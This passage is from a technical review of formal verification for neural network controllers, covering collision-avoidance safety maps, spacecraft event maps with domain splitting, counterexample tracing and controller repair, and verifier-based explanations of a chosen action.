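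After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, the program had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The published map shows these in green and the rest in red. The researchers did not search for failing trajectories, so all the red cells are unproved. The researchers suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a red cell. This is reasonable because it requires only that the green cells be right.

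Clavière and colleagues also claim that the map has value for "explainability". Coverage was around 75 per cent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and between 85 and 100 per cent elsewhere. From this they infer that the most critical encounters come from the sides rather than from straight ahead. That inference is weak, because low coverage might instead mark places where the advisories are hard to bound. The same two regions took about 50,000 seconds to analyse, against 1,000 or less elsewhere, so they were certainly hard for the verifier. Whenever a box of states allowed several advisories, the program followed them all, and once it had more than five boxes it merged the closest pairs. Each merger can add states that never occur.

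Some encounters with an intruder straight ahead are certain to fail, whatever network is used. An intruder that starts 8,000 feet ahead and flies directly at the ownship reaches it in about six seconds. In this model the first advisory takes effect after one second, and even if the ownship then makes an immediate strong turn, the aircraft come within about 485 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot limit. A few simulations from the red cells would have separated such cases from the verifier's own errors.

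The researchers' other observation, that the map is roughly symmetrical between left and right, is sounder. The geometry of the problem suggests the map should be symmetrical, and a network with a large bias to one side would probably have produced a lopsided one.

### Decision boundaries and probabilities

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) returned to VerticalCAS in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, with a better way to choose the cells. (Sydney Katz led this work; Guy Katz led Reluplex.) Their program starts with one cell that covers everything and splits it wherever the network might issue more than one advisory. To save time, it first runs the network at the corners of each cell. If the advisories differ between corners, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions in which the advisories differ. On a reduced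 problem with a fixed intruder descent rate, this method took 5.5 seconds. Splitting along every dimension took 21.9 seconds, and a uniform grid of the smallest cells took 235.5 seconds.

The result also shows the controller's policy. Large cells fill the regions where the network always issues the same advisory, and small cells line the boundaries where the advisory changes. For each single-advisory cell, an engineer has a guarantee such as "for every state in this box, the network orders a climb". This is closer to a readable rule than a safety map is, because it describes what the controller does and not only what happens afterwards. It still doesn't explain why the network orders a climb, and the method works only for controllers with few inputs.

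In the safety map, Katz and colleagues replaced the safe and unproved labels with an upper bound on the probability of a near-collision. A yes-or-no analysis must reject a system if any sequence of accelerations, however unlikely, leads to a collision. Their model instead gives each acceleration a probability and assumes, for instance, that the ownship accelerates against its advisory 20 per cent of the time. For each cell, the program assumes that the network issues the worst advisory it might issue there, and that each possible acceleration takes the aircraft to the worst cell it might enter next. The bound can therefore overestimate the probability of a near-collision under the model, but never underestimate it.

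How much too high depends on the cells. On the reduced problem, the highest bound 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation fell as the program refined the grid:

| Cells | Highest bound on the probability of near-collision |
|---|---|
| 340,000 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 0.0268 |

The networks were the same in every row. With the coarsest grid, the analysis could not rule out that a collision was certain, and with the finest it guaranteed a probability below 3 per cent. Reports should give the grid size with such a bound, or readers will mistake imprecision in the analysis for risk from the controller. For the full problem, the highest bound was 0.0605 after about ten days of computing. It occurred in a cell where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. The bounds followed the same pattern as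 random simulations and were somewhat higher, as upper bounds should be. The analysis also exposed an error in the ranges the team had used to generate its networks.

### What newer verifiers do differently

The studies of 2019 to 2021 mostly bounded the network with one tool and the physics with another. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial treats the closed loop of network and physical model as one chain of operations. Linear bounds can then pass through the whole chain, which keeps the connection between x and u that interval arithmetic lost in the worked example. But for longer horizons, the tutorial's basic method encloses the reachable states in a box after every step, so some overestimation still builds up.

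The verifier also handles tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor, and it uses a better rule for cutting them. A simple program cuts a box's longest side. Alpha-beta-CROWN usually multiplies each side's length by that variable's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. If a box measures 0.2 by 2 and the coefficients are 8 and 0.5, the products are 1.6 and 1.0, so the verifier cuts the short side, which should tighten the bound more.

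The verifier also makes the labels more informative by searching for a counterexample before it tries to prove anything, so cells with real failures are less likely to be left unproved. The search starts from many points and follows the gradient towards a violation. If it finds none, the verifier computes a bound for the whole box. If that fails, it splits the box and searches again inside the smaller cells.

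Engineers can also avoid following trajectories altogether. They supply a function V, a sort of energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and ask the verifier to prove that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1 and every x in a region where V is below a chosen level. The verifier must also prove that the next state stays inside the box under analysis. Every trajectory from the region then converges to the target, with no time limit. In the worked example V(x) = x is enough, because each step halves it, and the proof no longer weakens at the second step. Such a function is a kind of reason for the outcome: the system is safe because its "energy" keeps falling. But V is often a trained neural network too, and then an engineer can read it no better than the controller.

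Training can also make the proof easier. "Certified training" includes the verifier's bounds in the score that the network learns to improve. In the tutorial's example, a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Two controllers' maps may therefore differ partly because of how the controllers were trained for verification.

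None of these improvements produces a map automatically. The tutorial's verification command returns one answer for the whole box, and the algorithm discards each small cell after proving it. An engineer who wants a map has to choose the cells in advance and run the verifier on each one.

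## Reading a safety map: two spacecraft controllers

Evans and Armellin's program automatically divides the starting region into cells, cutting wherever its calculation becomes too inaccurate, and colours each cell by the worst outcome it computes there. They tried it on two simulated spacecraft, one approaching a target about 700 metres away and one flying from Earth to Mars. Engineers can learn a good deal from both maps, but a green cell is not quite proved safe.

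### How the program builds a map

Evans and Armellin use the network's output as the thrust term in the spacecraft's equations of motion, so the starting state alone determines the whole trajectory. In this model the thrust direction changes continuously, whereas a real flight computer would update it at intervals.

The program then follows many trajectories at once. To cover starts near 500 metres, for example, it begins with 500 + δ, where δ stands for any small displacement, and carries δ through every step of the calculation. The result is a Taylor polynomial that gives the later state for a continuous range of starts. This technique, called differential algebra, comes from research on particle accelerators. It requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU networks because they have kinks. Evans and Armellin's networks use sine functions instead.

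Spacecraft that start in different places arrive at different times, so the program compares them at an event, such as the closest approach to the target, rather than at a fixed time. It simulates the trajectory from the middle of the cell, finds when the event happens, and solves the event's condition for time as a polynomial in δ. For a trolley rolling at 2 metres per second towards a line 10 metres away, the crossing time is 5 + δ/2 seconds, where δ is any extra distance at the start. Substituting that time into the trajectory's polynomial gives an event map, which takes each starting state directly to the state at the event.

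A Taylor polynomial is accurate only near its centre. In *Propagation of Large Uncertainty Sets in Orbital Dynamics by Automatic Domain Splitting*, Wittig, Di Lizia and colleagues (2015) therefore halved a cell whenever its estimated error exceeded a tolerance, a method they developed to follow the uncertain orbit of the asteroid Apophis. Evans and Armellin use fourth-order polynomials, so halving a cell divides the error by about 2⁵, or 32. The program cuts along the variable that contributes most to the error.

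To estimate the error, it adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients of each order, fits an exponential curve to these sums and reads off the value for the first missing order. Suppose the closest distance to the target, in metres, is

8 + 0.8δ + 0.08δ² + 0.008δ³ + 0.0008δ⁴

where δ runs from −1 to 1 across the cell. Each coefficient is a tenth of the one before, so the estimated error is 0.00008. No power of δ is ever larger than 1 in size, so interval arithmetic bounds the polynomial by 8 ± 0.8888. The program adds the estimated error to both ends and gets a range of about 7.11 to 8.89 metres. With a limit of 9 metres, the cell is green.

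The two test cases differ greatly in scale:

| | Rendezvous | Earth–Mars transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | position and velocity in a plane (4) | position, velocity and mass (7) |
| Hidden layers | 5 of 32 neurons | 5 of 64 neurons |
| Nominal flight time | 3.34 hours | 1,113.8 days |
| Starting region | ±55 m by ±150 m | ±125,000 km by ±125,000 km by ±25,000 km |
| Event | closest approach to the target | arrival within 577,000 km of Mars |
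| Cells | 35 | 478 |

Both networks choose only the direction of thrust. They learned it by imitating the fastest possible trajectories, from ten million examples each.

### The rendezvous map

Evans and Armellin set tolerances of 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second and combined them into one score:

L = ½ [(position error / 5 m)² + (velocity error / 0.01 m/s)²]

A cell passes if L cannot exceed 1 anywhere in it. Thirty of the 35 cells passed, and they cover 92.2 per cent of the starting region. The highest bound on L in the other five was 2.33.

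All five of those cells lie in a strip less than 20 metres wide at one edge of the region, where x is greater than 541 metres, and the worst results are towards the two ends of the strip. Their location is the most useful result, because an engineer could use it to write a simple operating rule that the network takes over only when x is below 541 metres, for any y in the region.

The bound of 2.33 also limits how bad a failure can be. A trajectory with that score would still pass within 10.8 metres of the target, with a velocity error of at most 0.022 metres per second. Whether errors of this size matter depends on the controller that takes over for the next stage.

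However, a green cell doesn't guarantee the 5-metre tolerance, because the factor of ½ means a spacecraft with no velocity error could miss by 7.1 metres and still score 1. A limit of 0.5 on L would guarantee that each tolerance is met. The score also applies only to the moment of closest approach, so a green cell gives no information about the path before it or what happens afterwards.

Cell size also shows where the outcome depends on the start in a strongly nonlinear way, because the program cuts more finely there. The five unacceptable cells make up 14 per cent of the cells but under 8 per cent of the area, so the program cut more finely there than elsewhere. In a study of the asteroid Apophis that produced 2,497 cells, Wittig and colleagues found that the small ones marked starting orbits that could bring it close to Earth in 2036 or 2037. On average, the program had cut each final cell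 5.9 times along the size of the orbit and 2.9 times along the asteroid's position on it, but it never cut along two of the other four variables. Such counts show which starting errors matter most, but Evans and Armellin do not report them for their controllers.

### The Earth–Mars map

For the second spacecraft, the limit is on its speed relative to Mars when it enters the planet's sphere of influence, the region where Martian gravity dominates. That speed must not exceed about 326 metres per second. Evans and Armellin give no overall percentage, but they report that starting errors towards −x and +y keep the speed within the limit, while errors towards +x and −y push it over, and larger errors push it further. Errors in z make little difference.

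They also report that even an infinitesimal displacement from the nominal start towards +x and −y puts the spacecraft in an unsafe cell. They say one could argue that the controller is inadequate and may need retraining and a new assessment.

The overall trend is a good reason to retrain, but the point about infinitesimal displacements is weaker than it sounds. The nominal start is at the centre of the region, and the program always cuts cells in half, so the first cuts run through the nominal start and leave it on the edges of the cells around it. Each cell has a single colour, which depends on the worst bound anywhere inside it. These cells are large, with an average volume equal to that of a cube 19,000 kilometres across. Arrival speed varies smoothly with the starting position, and the nominal start also belongs to a neighbouring cell that is within the limit. A displacement of one kilometre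 should therefore change the speed very little, and the limit might first be exceeded thousands of kilometres away.

Evans and Armellin could check this by differentiating the polynomial they already have for a cell at the nominal start, which would give the change in arrival speed per kilometre of displacement. An engineer would learn more about sensitivity from that number than from the colour.

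The map doesn't show why the network does worse towards +x and −y. Physics alone is an unlikely cause, because Evans and Armellin sampled 10,000 optimal trajectories and none arrived faster than 296.25 metres per second. If those samples covered the same starting region, a better controller could meet the limit there. The training examples may have been too sparse in that direction, small steering errors may have built up over three years, or the computed bounds may be loose. The paper contains no simulated failures that would help to decide between these explanations.

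### How strong is the guarantee?

Evans and Armellin's bounds are not sound, because they include an estimated error instead of a proven one. Take the polynomial from earlier and suppose that the true distance has one more term, 0.5δ⁵. The program stops at the fourth order, so it computes the same five coefficients and the same estimated error of 0.00008, and it still marks the cell green. But at δ = 1 the real distance is 9.39 metres, which is over the limit. If the program halved the cell, the extra term would affect the new polynomials, but the estimated error is too small to trigger a split.

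Such a function may be rare in practice, but a proof has to exclude it. Evans and Armellin's extrapolation is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, although they argue that it is because they add up the absolute values of the coefficients. A least-squares curve runs through the middle of its data, so some of the sums can lie above it, and so can the next one. The extrapolation also covers only the first missing order. If each order is half the size of the one before, the missing terms together can be twice the estimate.

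*Single-Impulse Reachable Set in Arbitrary Dynamics Using Polynomials* (2025), which applies domain splitting to spacecraft manoeuvres, assumes that the coefficients decay exponentially. In *Long Term Nonlinear Propagation of Uncertainties in Perturbed Geocentric Dynamics* (2014), the method's inventors are also cautious, describing its framework as "non-verified". ESA, by contrast, calls the error term an "over-estimate" on its project page.

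Wittig and colleagues also measured the error directly. They followed a set of orbits around the Sun with different splitting tolerances, then compared the polynomials with ordinary simulations from the centre, the corners and 100 random points of each cell. Three of their seven settings show the range:

| Splitting tolerance | Largest error found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.31 × 10⁻² | 33 |
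| 10⁻⁵ | 2.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 22 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.61 × 10⁻⁷ | 96 |

The actual error exceeded the tolerance every time. Wittig and colleagues explain that cutting can't remove error that has already built up. Evans and Armellin check the error at the event and calculate new polynomials for each half, which should help, so these ratios may not apply to their maps. But they publish no similar comparison, and they don't report how much of each bound came from the estimated error or whether any cell reached the maximum number of cuts, which was 15 for the rendezvous and 12 for the Mars transfer. Wittig and colleagues marked such cells as incomplete.

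**The integrator** adds its own error. Evans and Armellin calculate trajectories with a Runge–Kutta method, which replaces continuous motion with finite steps, and their error term doesn't cover the difference. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, explain that validated integrators compute a guaranteed bound on this difference at every step. Their own method doesn't account for it either, so they state their guarantees for the step-by-step model. Evans and Armellin use a high-order method with a variable step, so this is probably the smallest of the problems, but a proof about continuous flight would need the bound.

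**The starting region** varies only in position. The rendezvous map is a two-dimensional slice through a four-dimensional set of states, and the Mars map is a three-dimensional slice through seven dimensions. Every start has exactly the nominal velocity and, in the Mars case, the nominal mass. Without orbital effects, an uncorrected velocity error of 0.01 metres per second would carry a spacecraft about 120 metres over 3.34 hours, which is comparable to the size of the whole region. The network would correct at least some of this drift, but the map doesn't show how much. The figure of 92.2 per cent therefore applies only to the slice, not to all the states a real spacecraft might be in at handover.

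**The Mars limit** is 10 per cent above the fastest arrival speed among the 10,000 sampled optimal trajectories, so a cell is unsafe if the spacecraft might arrive noticeably faster than an optimal one would. Evans and Armellin do not base the limit on the speed the spacecraft could handle on arrival, so exceeding it may not endanger the mission. More samples might have included a faster optimal trajectory, which would have raised the limit and turned some cells green.

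Strictly speaking, then, the green cells are unproved, like the red ones. The green cells still have much better support than a handful of simulations could give, because each polynomial covers a whole cell and the program checks how quickly its terms shrink. Evans and Armellin describe the 92.2 per cent as "assessed as safe", which is a fair label. An engineer could strengthen the evidence by simulating random starts from the green cells, especially those with bounds close to the limit, and comparing the results with the polynomials.

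A sound version of the method would replace the estimate with Taylor models, which have guaranteed error margins. *POLAR* (2021), a verifier for neural network controllers, stores the margin as an interval and updates it with every addition or multiplication. When it multiplies two Taylor models, the new interval has to include each old interval times the range of the other polynomial, the product of the two intervals, and all terms above the chosen order. Because the interval accounts for all the error, the final range always contains the true value.

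The drawback is that the intervals can grow until they are useless. When Wittig and colleagues earlier tried a verified Taylor-model integrator on Apophis, it could follow the asteroid only until shortly after its close encounter with Earth in 2029. With estimated errors, they could follow many of the cells to 2038. Wide cells are especially difficult. In an example from Xie and Alanwar, a tenth-order Taylor polynomial with a rigorous remainder gives a range 30 million times too wide for the function 1/(1 + 25x²) with x between −1 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial, fitted to the whole interval instead of its centre, gives a range only 1.3 times too wide. So a sound map of the two spacecraft might need many more cells or leave more of the region unproved, though better polynomials could partly offset this.

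### Event maps without cells

In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024), Origer, Izzo and colleagues at the European Space Agency used the same kind of event map to answer a different question. They studied three small networks: one that flew a spacecraft from the asteroid belt to a planet-like target, one that landed a spacecraft on the asteroid Psyche, and one that steered a racing drone through a gate. Instead of dividing the starting states into cells, they computed one polynomial for each network around a single nominal trajectory, then estimated how far from that trajectory they could trust the polynomial.

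Their estimate is the radius of convergence, the distance within which the infinite Taylor series converges to the right value. A theorem gives this radius from the coefficients of infinitely many orders, but Origer and colleagues had only seven or eight, and they note that their figures are approximate. They also varied one quantity at a time, so the radii don't cover a spacecraft with errors in both position and velocity. Even where the infinite series converges, the sum of its first eight orders can still differ noticeably from the right value.

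In tests with 10,000 random displacements of each quantity, all three networks handled errors larger than the radius. The radius therefore marks where the polynomial becomes unreliable, not where the controller fails. An engineer who read it as a safety boundary would be too cautious about the network in these cases, and would still have no proof of how the network behaves inside the boundary.

For the landing, Origer and colleagues used a requirement like those in real mission documents. The spacecraft had to reach an altitude of one kilometre at no more than 15 metres per second in at least 95 per cent of cases, with its starting mass uncertain by 5 per cent either way. Because Psyche has such an irregular shape, they trained a second network, with 56 parameters, to represent the one-kilometre surface. They calculated the average arrival velocity and its spread from the polynomial, assumed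 that velocities follow a normal distribution, and drew samples from it. In 98 per cent of the samples, the spacecraft met the speed limit.

That figure is easier to use than a map when the requirement is a percentage, but it depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution. Only the mass varies, and it is uniformly distributed. If the arrival speed changes roughly in proportion to the mass, the published average and spread imply a maximum speed of about 14 metres per second, and every landing would meet the requirement. The 2 per cent of failures may therefore come from the tails of the normal curve and not from the controller. Evaluating the polynomial directly across the range of masses would show whether any landings actually fail.

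*High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (Izzo, Origer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2025) took the approach further, with examples that include a comet landing and a drone. The coefficients of an event map, which the paper calls "event transition tensors", describe how each starting error, alone or in combination with others, changes the outcome. A coloured cell doesn't show that detail. This paper too refers to certifying neural networks, but it describes a fully rigorous proof as an open challenge.

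## Tracing an unproved region to a fault and a fix

An unproved cell, like the red ones on the two spacecraft maps, gives an engineer a place to look but no failure to look at. Getting from there to a fault takes five steps:

1. Split the cell and run the verifier on the parts, to clear away whatever only loose bounds had left unproved.
2. Search what remains for a real failing trajectory, for example by simulating from many starting states. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification and warn that it offers no guarantee when it finds nothing.
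3. Relabel the parts. Some may now be proved safe or shown unsafe, and the rest stay unproved.
4. Follow the failing trajectory back to the last decision at which another action would still have prevented the failure.
5. Decide whether the network, the property or the model is at fault.

A car that hits a wall with its brakes fully on made its mistake earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) defines the "losing set" as the states from which no actions can avoid a failure. To trace the fault, engineers need to find the decision that took the system into that set.

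If the trajectory started in the losing set, the property is impossible to satisfy from that state. If the failure disappears in a more accurate simulator, the fault is more likely in the model. If the trajectory is harmless, the property is too strict, as φ2 was for ACAS Xu. Otherwise the fault is probably in the network or its training.

### Working back from the collision

Bak and Tran searched for failures in ACAS Xu by working backward from near-collisions. They divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 pieces, each a small range of positions, speeds and headings with one previous advisory. For each piece, their program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps only the ones where the system would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision. It repeats this second by second. If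 it runs out of earlier states, the near-collisions in that piece cannot happen. If it gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found an encounter that begins normally and ends in a near-collision.

No program can run a network on every state in a continuous range, so Bak and Tran analysed a modified system that rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before each decision. The network then has a single output for each grid cell, so their program never has to bound it. But a collision in the rounded system may not happen in the original, so the program replays it without rounding. If there is no collision in the replay, the program halves one of the grid sizes and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends either with a real collision or with a proof of safety, though the proof covers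 only the rounded system.

Working backwards, Bak and Tran found the first real collisions in less than a minute. Random simulation also finds collisions, about 17 in every 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude. But in 150 million such simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second or an intruder slower than 928. The backward search found one with the ownship at 882 feet per second and another with the intruder at 390. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have declared the system safe for any ownship above 500 feet per second.

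### What four collisions reveal

Bak and Tran published second-by-second traces of four collisions:

| | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | Turned right as soon as the intruder came into range |
| B | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | Turned back into the intruder's path |
| C | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | Turned right for over a minute, until the end |
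| D | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | Switched from a weak left to a strong right turn |

The model is unlikely to be the cause, because its idealised assumptions favour safety. The published positions and speeds are also enough to calculate what would have happened under other advisories in the same model.

In collision A the aircraft came within 309 feet of each other. The ownship turned right, onto nearly the same heading as an aircraft flying almost eight times as fast, which then caught up from behind. A weak left turn, begun at the same moment and held, would have kept them about 2,750 feet apart. The direction of the turn is therefore a more likely fault than the system's range. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the system can turn earlier, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

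The ownship in collision B needed no advisory, because it would have missed the intruder by more than 4,200 feet if it had kept flying straight. Bak and Tran find this case particularly concerning because developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

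In Collision C, the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. Bak and Tran judge from the plotted paths that the system could have avoided the collision by not turning right in the last few seconds, and the numbers support this. Switching to a strong left turn five seconds before the end would have left the aircraft about 850 feet apart. One second later, no sequence of advisories could have kept them 500 feet apart. The decision five seconds before the end was therefore the last one that could have prevented the collision, though not necessarily the worst, since the system had been turning the same way for over a minute.

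The switch in collision D comes just as the intruder passes behind the ownship and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran call this jump the likely cause, but they do not test it. An engineer could run the network on the same positions with the bearing written both ways, then replay the encounter with the weak left turn continued. If the advisories differ and the replay is safe, the jump caused this collision, and other encounters in which an intruder crosses behind the ownship would be worth checking. Such a pattern is hard to spot in a 159-second trace, and researchers at Bosch have tested whether added explanations help engineers understand counterexamples.

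On its own, a counterexample shows only that one failure exists. It becomes evidence of a cause when someone changes the suspected factor and the failure disappears. The evidence is stronger if the change works across a whole region, as the rule against second reversals did in the VerticalCAS proof.

### States where the decision settles the outcome

Finding the last decision that mattered takes a few calculations for one trajectory. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, look for all such decisions at once in a simplified game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same horizontal speed and choose only their vertical acceleration. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, which can accelerate slightly harder. Using the physics of the game and not the network, the researchers sort its states into four groups:

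- **Safeable**: the ownship can still escape at the next step, whatever it does now.
- **Critical**: it can still escape at the next step if it chooses a suitable action now.
- **Unsafe**: no action now guarantees that it can escape at the next step.
- **Fail**: a collision is happening or inevitable.

Only the critical states need checking because, as *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* explains, those are where the choice of action determines future safety. Genin and colleagues divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000, or 0.8 per cent, were critical. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, proved the network safe in 21,400 critical cubes, and over 90 per cent of the others had a counterexample. The network therefore made an unsafe choice somewhere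 in about four out of five critical cubes.

Genin and colleagues count it as good news that only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a critical cube. This is limited reassurance, because the figure measures how often the network's decisions were critical rather than how good they were. However, the counterexamples assume the worst possible intruder, and many might not lead to a collision with ordinary traffic.

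A failing critical cube explains more than a failing starting state. It identifies a decision, and the same calculation gives the accelerations that would have been safe there. Critical cubes also exclude encounters that no controller could survive, which Clavière and colleagues' map of ACAS Xu did not separate from the rest. But the method requires knowing the limits of what any controller could achieve, and Kresse and colleagues point out that calculating a losing set exactly can be intractable.

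### Listing every failing decision

Teuber and colleagues get their limits from a control envelope that engineers have already proved safe. Their program, Mosaic, lists every region of inputs in which a network breaks the envelope. It relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into flat-sided regions and the output follows a single linear formula within each one. When the verifier finds a bad input, Mosaic takes the whole region containing it. The envelope's conditions are often curved, and the verifier uses straight-line approximations of them. Mosaic therefore checks the region against the exact conditions with an SMT solver, and discards it if the approximation alone caused the apparent failure.

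For intruders in level flight, six of the eight VerticalCAS networks broke the envelope:

| Previous advisory | Failing regions | Time to first | Time for full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | 49,428 | 2 min | 5.5 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 34,658 | 5 min | 5.2 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | 5,360 | 58 min | 4.1 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | 11,323 | 22 min | 4.9 h |
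| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | 5,259 | 83 min | 3.7 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | 7,846 | 32 min | 4.5 h |

In one example, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switches to a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide.

The counts depend on how finely each network's linear pieces divide the failing area, so they don't rank the networks by danger. A small area cut into many pieces gets a higher count than a large one cut into few. An engineer also can't read through 49,428 regions, and would learn more from their total volume or from the heights and speeds at which they cluster. Unlike a handful of examples, the full list provides a guarantee about everything outside it, so in the states that Mosaic analysed, a fallback controller would need to take over only inside the listed regions.

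### From the result to a remedy

The simplest remedy is to keep the controller out of the failing region. Bak and Tran did this for ACAS Xu by limiting their proof to fast ownships, which took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. They also tried restricting the intruder to low speeds, but collisions such as D remained.

Engineers can instead add training data from the failing region, but retraining may change the network's behaviour everywhere. It also may not lead to a proof, as happened with Prebet and colleagues' second network. A more cautious algorithm, by Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, corrects a controller at one known counterexample while keeping a separate set of states safe. Other states outside that set may still fail for the same reason.

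Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured the side effects of a broader repair. Their test case was a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided its starting states into 2,000 cells, ran a verifier on each and simulated 100 starts per cell. Their algorithm tries random changes to the network's weights, looking for ones that improve the failing cells, and rejects any change that makes a sampled start in a protected cell fail. The protected cells are those already proved safe, plus others that the algorithm adds as it repairs them.

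| | Proved safe | Unproved | Shown unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 |
| Repair without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 |
| Repair with protection | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |

Lu and colleagues report repairing 81.4 per cent of the failing cells, meaning that the sampled starts in those cells no longer fail. When they reran the verifier, it proved only 32 more cells than before, so most of the repaired cells still lack a proof. Without protection, nine cells lost their proof.

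On the mountain car, the same algorithm repaired 123 of 523 failing cells. That should have left 400, but 410 cells contained failures afterwards. No proved cell lost its proof, so the published totals imply that ten unproved cells, which the algorithm doesn't protect, had begun to fail.

Kresse and colleagues avoid such side effects by changing the controller only where verification fails. Their program, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a grid and output one fixed action in each cell. When the reachable set touches a forbidden state, the program tries other actions in the cell where the failure arose. If none keeps the system safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows the system to stay safe for two steps, and so on. It stores the new actions as exceptions, leaves all other cells unchanged and verifies the closed loop again.

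They compared ReachECO with other repairs on a cruise-control task in which a car must not hit the one ahead. In some tests the repair method received the losing set in advance, and in others it knew only that a collision was forbidden:

| Repair | Losing set given | Time | Actions changed | Passed verification afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 s | 8% | yes |
| Retraining on regions from the verifier BBReach | yes | 25 s | 97% | yes |
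| Retraining on Mosaic's regions | yes | 1,760 s | 48% | yes |
| Adding a corrective network for Mosaic's regions | yes | 88 s | 1% | unknown |
| ReachECO | no | 19 s | 13% | yes |
| Further training with a safety reward | no | 47 s | 41% | no |

Retraining on a verifier's failing regions can therefore end in a proof, but here it changed about half or more of the controller's actions. The corrective network changed far fewer, though it started from a safer controller. The verifier also could not handle the combined network. The comparison is uneven because the two Mosaic repairs and the safety reward used ordinary ReLU networks instead of grid controllers.

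ReachECO's other tests include a clear repair and an ambiguous one. In a spacecraft-docking task, one controller failed in about 24 per cent of simulated runs, and changing 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000, was enough to verify it. In the other test, a simulated car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 random runs, but its reachable set touched a forbidden state at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulated trajectories almost never entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues say the original problem in those cells may have been either a rare failure or over-approximation, so a successful repair does not prove that the controller had a fault.

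Certified training can also serve as a remedy. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) computes bounds on the reachable sets at every training iteration and penalises the network when the bounds overlap an obstacle or grow large. These penalties don't guarantee safety, so the finished controller still needs a check. In simulation, a wheeled robot and a drone both reached their goals, and the final bounds stayed clear of the obstacles for every state in a small starting set.

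Chaudhury and colleagues also trained the robot's controller twice, with a strong and a weak penalty on the size of the bounds. The two versions drove almost identically, but the strong penalty produced much tighter bounds. Retraining can therefore turn an unproved cell into a proved one with hardly any change in what the controller does. An engineer can check whether retraining removed a fault by starting the new controller from the states where the old one failed. If the old controller has no known failures, the new proof is not evidence that the old one had a fault.

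## Asking the verifier why the controller chose an action

An engineer who traces a failure backwards ends at a single decision, such as a strong right turn where a left turn would have been safe. A safety map can't show why the network output that turn, but the same verifier can find which inputs were enough to produce it and which would have had to change to produce a different action.

### Sufficient inputs and decisive changes

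Let f be a controller that picks from a list of actions, s the input it received and a = f(s) the action it chose. A set E of inputs is sufficient if

for every permitted x: if xᵢ = sᵢ for all i in E, then f(x) = a

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when it loses any one of its inputs. A set C of inputs can change the action if

for some permitted x: xᵢ = sᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x) ≠ a

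A contrastive explanation is a set of this kind with no smaller one inside it.

Take an invented controller that receives a car's speed v, the gap g to the car ahead and the wetness w of the road, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The car brakes if

2v − g + 0.1w > 0

At v = 0.9, g = 0.5 and w = 0.3 the score is 1.33, so the car brakes. If v stays at 0.9 while the other two inputs take any values, the lowest possible score is 1.8 − 1 + 0 = 0.8. Fixing v alone therefore guarantees braking, which makes {v} an abductive explanation. Fixing g alone does not guarantee braking, because the score falls to −0.5 when v and w are both 0. Changing v alone can stop the braking, since the score is −0.07 at v = 0.2, so {v} is also a contrastive explanation.

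Anyone can work this out from the formula, but a network has no such formula to read. The usual algorithm therefore frees one input at a time:

1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input. Ask the verifier to prove that the action stays the same for all values of the free inputs.
3. If the proof succeeds, leave that input free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Go on to the next input until all have had a turn.

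For the braking controller, the calls might run as follows:

| Input tried | Inputs still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | v, g | 1.3 | leave w free |
| g | v | 0.8 | leave g free |
| v | none | −1 | fix v again |

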